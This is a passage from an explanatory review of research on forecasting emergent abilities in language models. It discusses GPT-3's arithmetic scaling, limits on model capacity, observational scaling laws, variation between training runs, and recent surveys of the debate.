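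The link between loss and ability also depends on the training text. Berti and colleagues report that Elhady and colleagues (2025) continued training Meta's Llama 2 7B on Basque, Arabic and Indonesian. One version was trained only on the new language, and another was also given 20% English. The two ended with almost the same loss on the new language but differed by up to seven points on multiple-choice tests. In Basque, the version with some English improved by eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar jump. Berti and colleagues call this a direct contradiction of Du and colleagues' thesis. That overstates the conflict, because Du and colleagues made their claim about models trained on the same text.

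#### Rare knowledge and limited capacity

Another result in the survey by Berti and colleagues might help explain why an ability would appear at a certain model size. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large amount of web text. The model memorized essentially nothing from the biographies unless their share of the text exceeded a critical level, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. That level was lower for larger models. The transition also appeared in the loss, so the scoring rule did not cause it.

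Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of limited capacity. A model reduces its loss most by spending capacity on whatever gives the largest reduction per unit, like someone packing a bag with the most valuable items per kilogram. Rare facts aren't worth learning until the model is large enough that further gains on ordinary text have become small. In their formula, the critical frequency of a fact is proportional to

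1 / M^(α + 1)

where M is the model's size and α is the exponent with which its loss on web text falls. With an α of 0.076, a model ten times larger would learn facts about twelve times rarer.

Arithmetic might behave in the same way. Exact sums are rare in web text, and longer ones are probably rarer, which would fit the order in which GPT-3 learned them. Addition differs from the biographies because it is a procedure rather than a list of facts, but Gu and colleagues found the same kind of transition on simple reasoning tasks, such as calculating a slope. Testing the idea on GPT-3 would require counts of arithmetic in its training text, and Brown and colleagues searched only for their own three-digit problems.

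### Whether smooth measures forecast exact match

Wei agreed that a smooth measure would be very significant if it could forecast the score people care about, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence of this. He and his co-authors had not been able to use the loss curves in the 2022 paper to predict when the scores would rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly objected in Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained which metrics would show abrupt improvement, or when, so the abilities were "still unpredictable" in that sense.

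A smoothly falling loss can still mislead a forecaster. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 0.10 to 0.20 and that of a wrong option from 0.12 to 0.25. The loss on the right option falls from 2.30 to 1.61, yet the model still picks the wrong one. Du and colleagues made this objection to *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, whose measure for the OPT models covered only the correct options. That measure improved smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks, but the wrong options were also becoming more probable, and the probabilities of correct and wrong options separated only at the end of training.

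Schaeffer later returned to the problem with other co-authors, in a paper that *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites. The title of Schaeffer's paper, a question about why predicting the abilities of frontier models from their scale has "remained elusive", is more cautious than his claims in 2023.

#### Larger tests and fine-tuned small models

A more direct approach is to measure exact match itself at success rates too low for an ordinary test to detect. In 2023, Hu and colleagues proposed forecasting emergent abilities with an "infinite resolution" metric, as Du and colleagues note. GPT-3's four-digit addition results show how much a higher resolution could help. The S-curve through the 6.7B and 13B scores forecasts 16% at 175B, but those scores come from so few correct answers that one standard deviation of sampling error gives forecasts from about 1% to 77%.

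If the researchers had used 200,000 problems and found the same success rates, the forecast range would have shrunk to between 12% and 20%. The 175B model scored 25.5%, so the forecast would have been too low but still a useful warning. There are 100 million ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999, so a test of that size was possible. Lower success rates take more attempts to measure. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within about 10% takes roughly 100 million attempts.

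Snell and colleagues (2024) suggested fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, some models acquired an emergent ability at a smaller size when fine-tuned on it. This suggests that they had enough capacity but had seen too few examples in ordinary training. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) similarly describes such abilities as present but inaccessible in the smaller models. A forecaster could then fine-tune a small model to preview what a larger one might do.

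Lee and colleagues found, by fine-tuning GPT-3, that a small model's value as a preview of larger ones depends heavily on the training examples. When the examples were plain sums, the two smaller models' accuracy stayed close to zero, which would have given little warning of what larger models could do. When the examples included every intermediate step, even the smallest model was nearly perfect. Fine-tuning shows that a small model can learn a skill, but not how large a model must be to learn it from ordinary text.

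#### Many public models on one curve

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected scores on eight standard benchmarks for 77 openly available models from 21 families, rather than training new ones. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. They interpret these three as general, reasoning and programming ability.

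Within each family, general ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training computation, but the slopes differed. Ten times the computation added 0.52 to the general score in the Llama 2 family and 0.13 in OPT. Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-curve relating the combined scores to performance on each harder task. This let them compare all the models on one axis, the computation a Llama 2 model would need to match each one.

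A single model family usually has three to five sizes, so a rise in scores can easily fall between two of them. Ruan and colleagues report that, across dozens of models, emergent abilities followed a smooth S-curve, which they could predict accurately using only models weaker than Llama 2 7B. They also predicted GPT-4's scores on tasks for AI agents from models weaker than GPT-3.5.

This is the most promising answer to Wei's challenge, but the forecast starts from a model's scores on other benchmarks. For a model that doesn't exist yet, someone must first extrapolate those scores from computation, using smaller models of the same family.

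The collection did not include the GPT-3 models, which OpenAI never released. Other model families could in principle fill the gap between 13B and 175B parameters, but for arithmetic this would work only if models of equal general ability were also equally good at addition. That is doubtful because some tokenizers split numbers into single digits and others don't.

#### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

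According to Berti and colleagues, Wu and Lo (2024) found a different reason for flat curves. They sorted test questions by difficulty. As model size increased, scores on the harder questions fell before rising, while scores on the easier ones rose, fell and rose again. These changes can cancel out in the average. If half of a test is easy and half is hard, a larger model might go from 30% to 40% on the easy half and from 20% to 10% on the hard half, leaving the average at 25%. When scores on both halves later rise together, the average jumps.

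Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to easy and hard questions, and their forecasts beat those from ordinary S-curves on MMLU, a Persian question-answering test and arithmetic benchmarks. Berti and colleagues point out that the method needs past results to sort the questions. The method also can't explain GPT-3's flat stretches on long sums. The smaller models scored between 0% and 0.15% on four-digit addition, and when the average is that close to zero, gains on some questions can't be offsetting losses on others.

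### Several training runs at each size

All of these analyses treat the score at a given size as fixed. Two models of the same size, trained on the same text, can score differently because their initial parameters and the order of the training text are random. Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to measure how much scores vary for this reason.

Their main task was addition, with the answer written last digit first and hints marking each digit's position. The models trained on numbers up to 35 digits long and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The researchers trained 200 models at each size, varying the number of layers and their width separately. At the smallest sizes, every run failed. With at least three layers, or a width of at least two attention heads (parallel units within a layer), some runs succeeded, and the scores split into a high group and a low group.

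As the models grew further, the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs both rose gradually. But the most common score jumped at one particular size, when the high-scoring group became larger than the low-scoring one. A researcher who trains a single model at each size is likely to see a similar jump. On a counting task with 250 runs per size, Zhao and colleagues could pick one series of runs that produced a steep curve and another that produced an almost straight line.

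Suppose training runs succeed with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at three neighbouring model sizes, and a success scores 90% and a failure 0%. The average score rises evenly from 18% to 45% to 72%. But a laboratory that trains one model per size would see a single leap from 0% to 90% about 64% of the time. Another 20% of the time, the score would fall from one size to the next at least once.

Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which changes continuously. The models still fell into two groups, contrary to the expectation that a continuous metric will smooth out the jumps, so exact-match scoring did not cause the split. The results don't support a fixed size threshold either, since some models succeeded at sizes well below the one where most did.

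To test larger models without training them from scratch, the researchers took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the top layers to random values and continued training on news text mixed with varying shares of MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them reached about that level. The 1.5-billion-parameter models were already consistent at 10%.

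The same could have happened with GPT-3, since Brown and colleagues reported only one model of each size. But luck alone probably doesn't explain the pattern, because the 13B model's addition scores fell as the numbers got longer, and LaMDA's arithmetic scores also began to rise at a large model size. Zhao and colleagues also used a different kind of test, which measured how well models handled longer numbers than they had trained on. They note that differences between runs can be benign on tests that resemble the training data. Settling the question for GPT-3 would take repeated training runs at 13B and above.

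Sun and Wang (2025) instead pooled models that other people had trained. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. Scores rose in waves, levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones, and sometimes declined after that. However, pooling can hide sharp transitions, because if each model family improves sharply but at a different size, the average over all families rises gradually. None of the twelve benchmarks tests bare sums or scrambled words.

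### What reviews in 2026 make of the evidence

Recent reviews have moved away from treating emergent abilities as either real or a "mirage". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* presents emergent abilities and then Schaeffer and colleagues' objection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, attributes some reported cases, but not all, to the choice of metric. It cites sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations during single training runs.

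Abrupt changes during training aren't direct evidence of abrupt changes with model size. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), for instance, reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary. This suggests that models can reorganize abruptly, but it is weak evidence about GPT-3's jump between 13B and 175B parameters.

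*From Approximation to Emergence* proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds across different metrics, prompts and subsets of questions, and if researchers can identify the mechanism responsible. They can look for one by disabling parts of a network and seeing whether the ability disappears. Changing the prompt gives mixed results on the 2020 curves, where accuracy on two-digit addition rises steeply between 6.7B and 13B parameters with one or 50 examples but only modestly with none.

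Lu and colleagues (2023), as described by Berti and colleagues, tested four model families, including GPT-3, on 22 tasks. On 20 of them, the models did only marginally better than guessing when the prompt had no worked examples. Lu and colleagues concluded that apparent emergent reasoning depends on learning from the prompt. GPT-3's results on word tasks fit this well, since even its largest model did poorly on them without examples. Its arithmetic results fit less well, because the same model got most two-digit additions right without any.

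Chen and colleagues (2024), also covered in the survey by Berti and colleagues, studied arithmetic in other language models and found that they build up internal representations of partial results digit by digit, with a marked change around the tenth layer. These representations improved accuracy but worked poorly for long numbers. If GPT-3 worked the same way, its trouble with four- and five-digit sums could come from losing track of partial results. Checking this would require the weights of the 2020 models, which OpenAI has not released.
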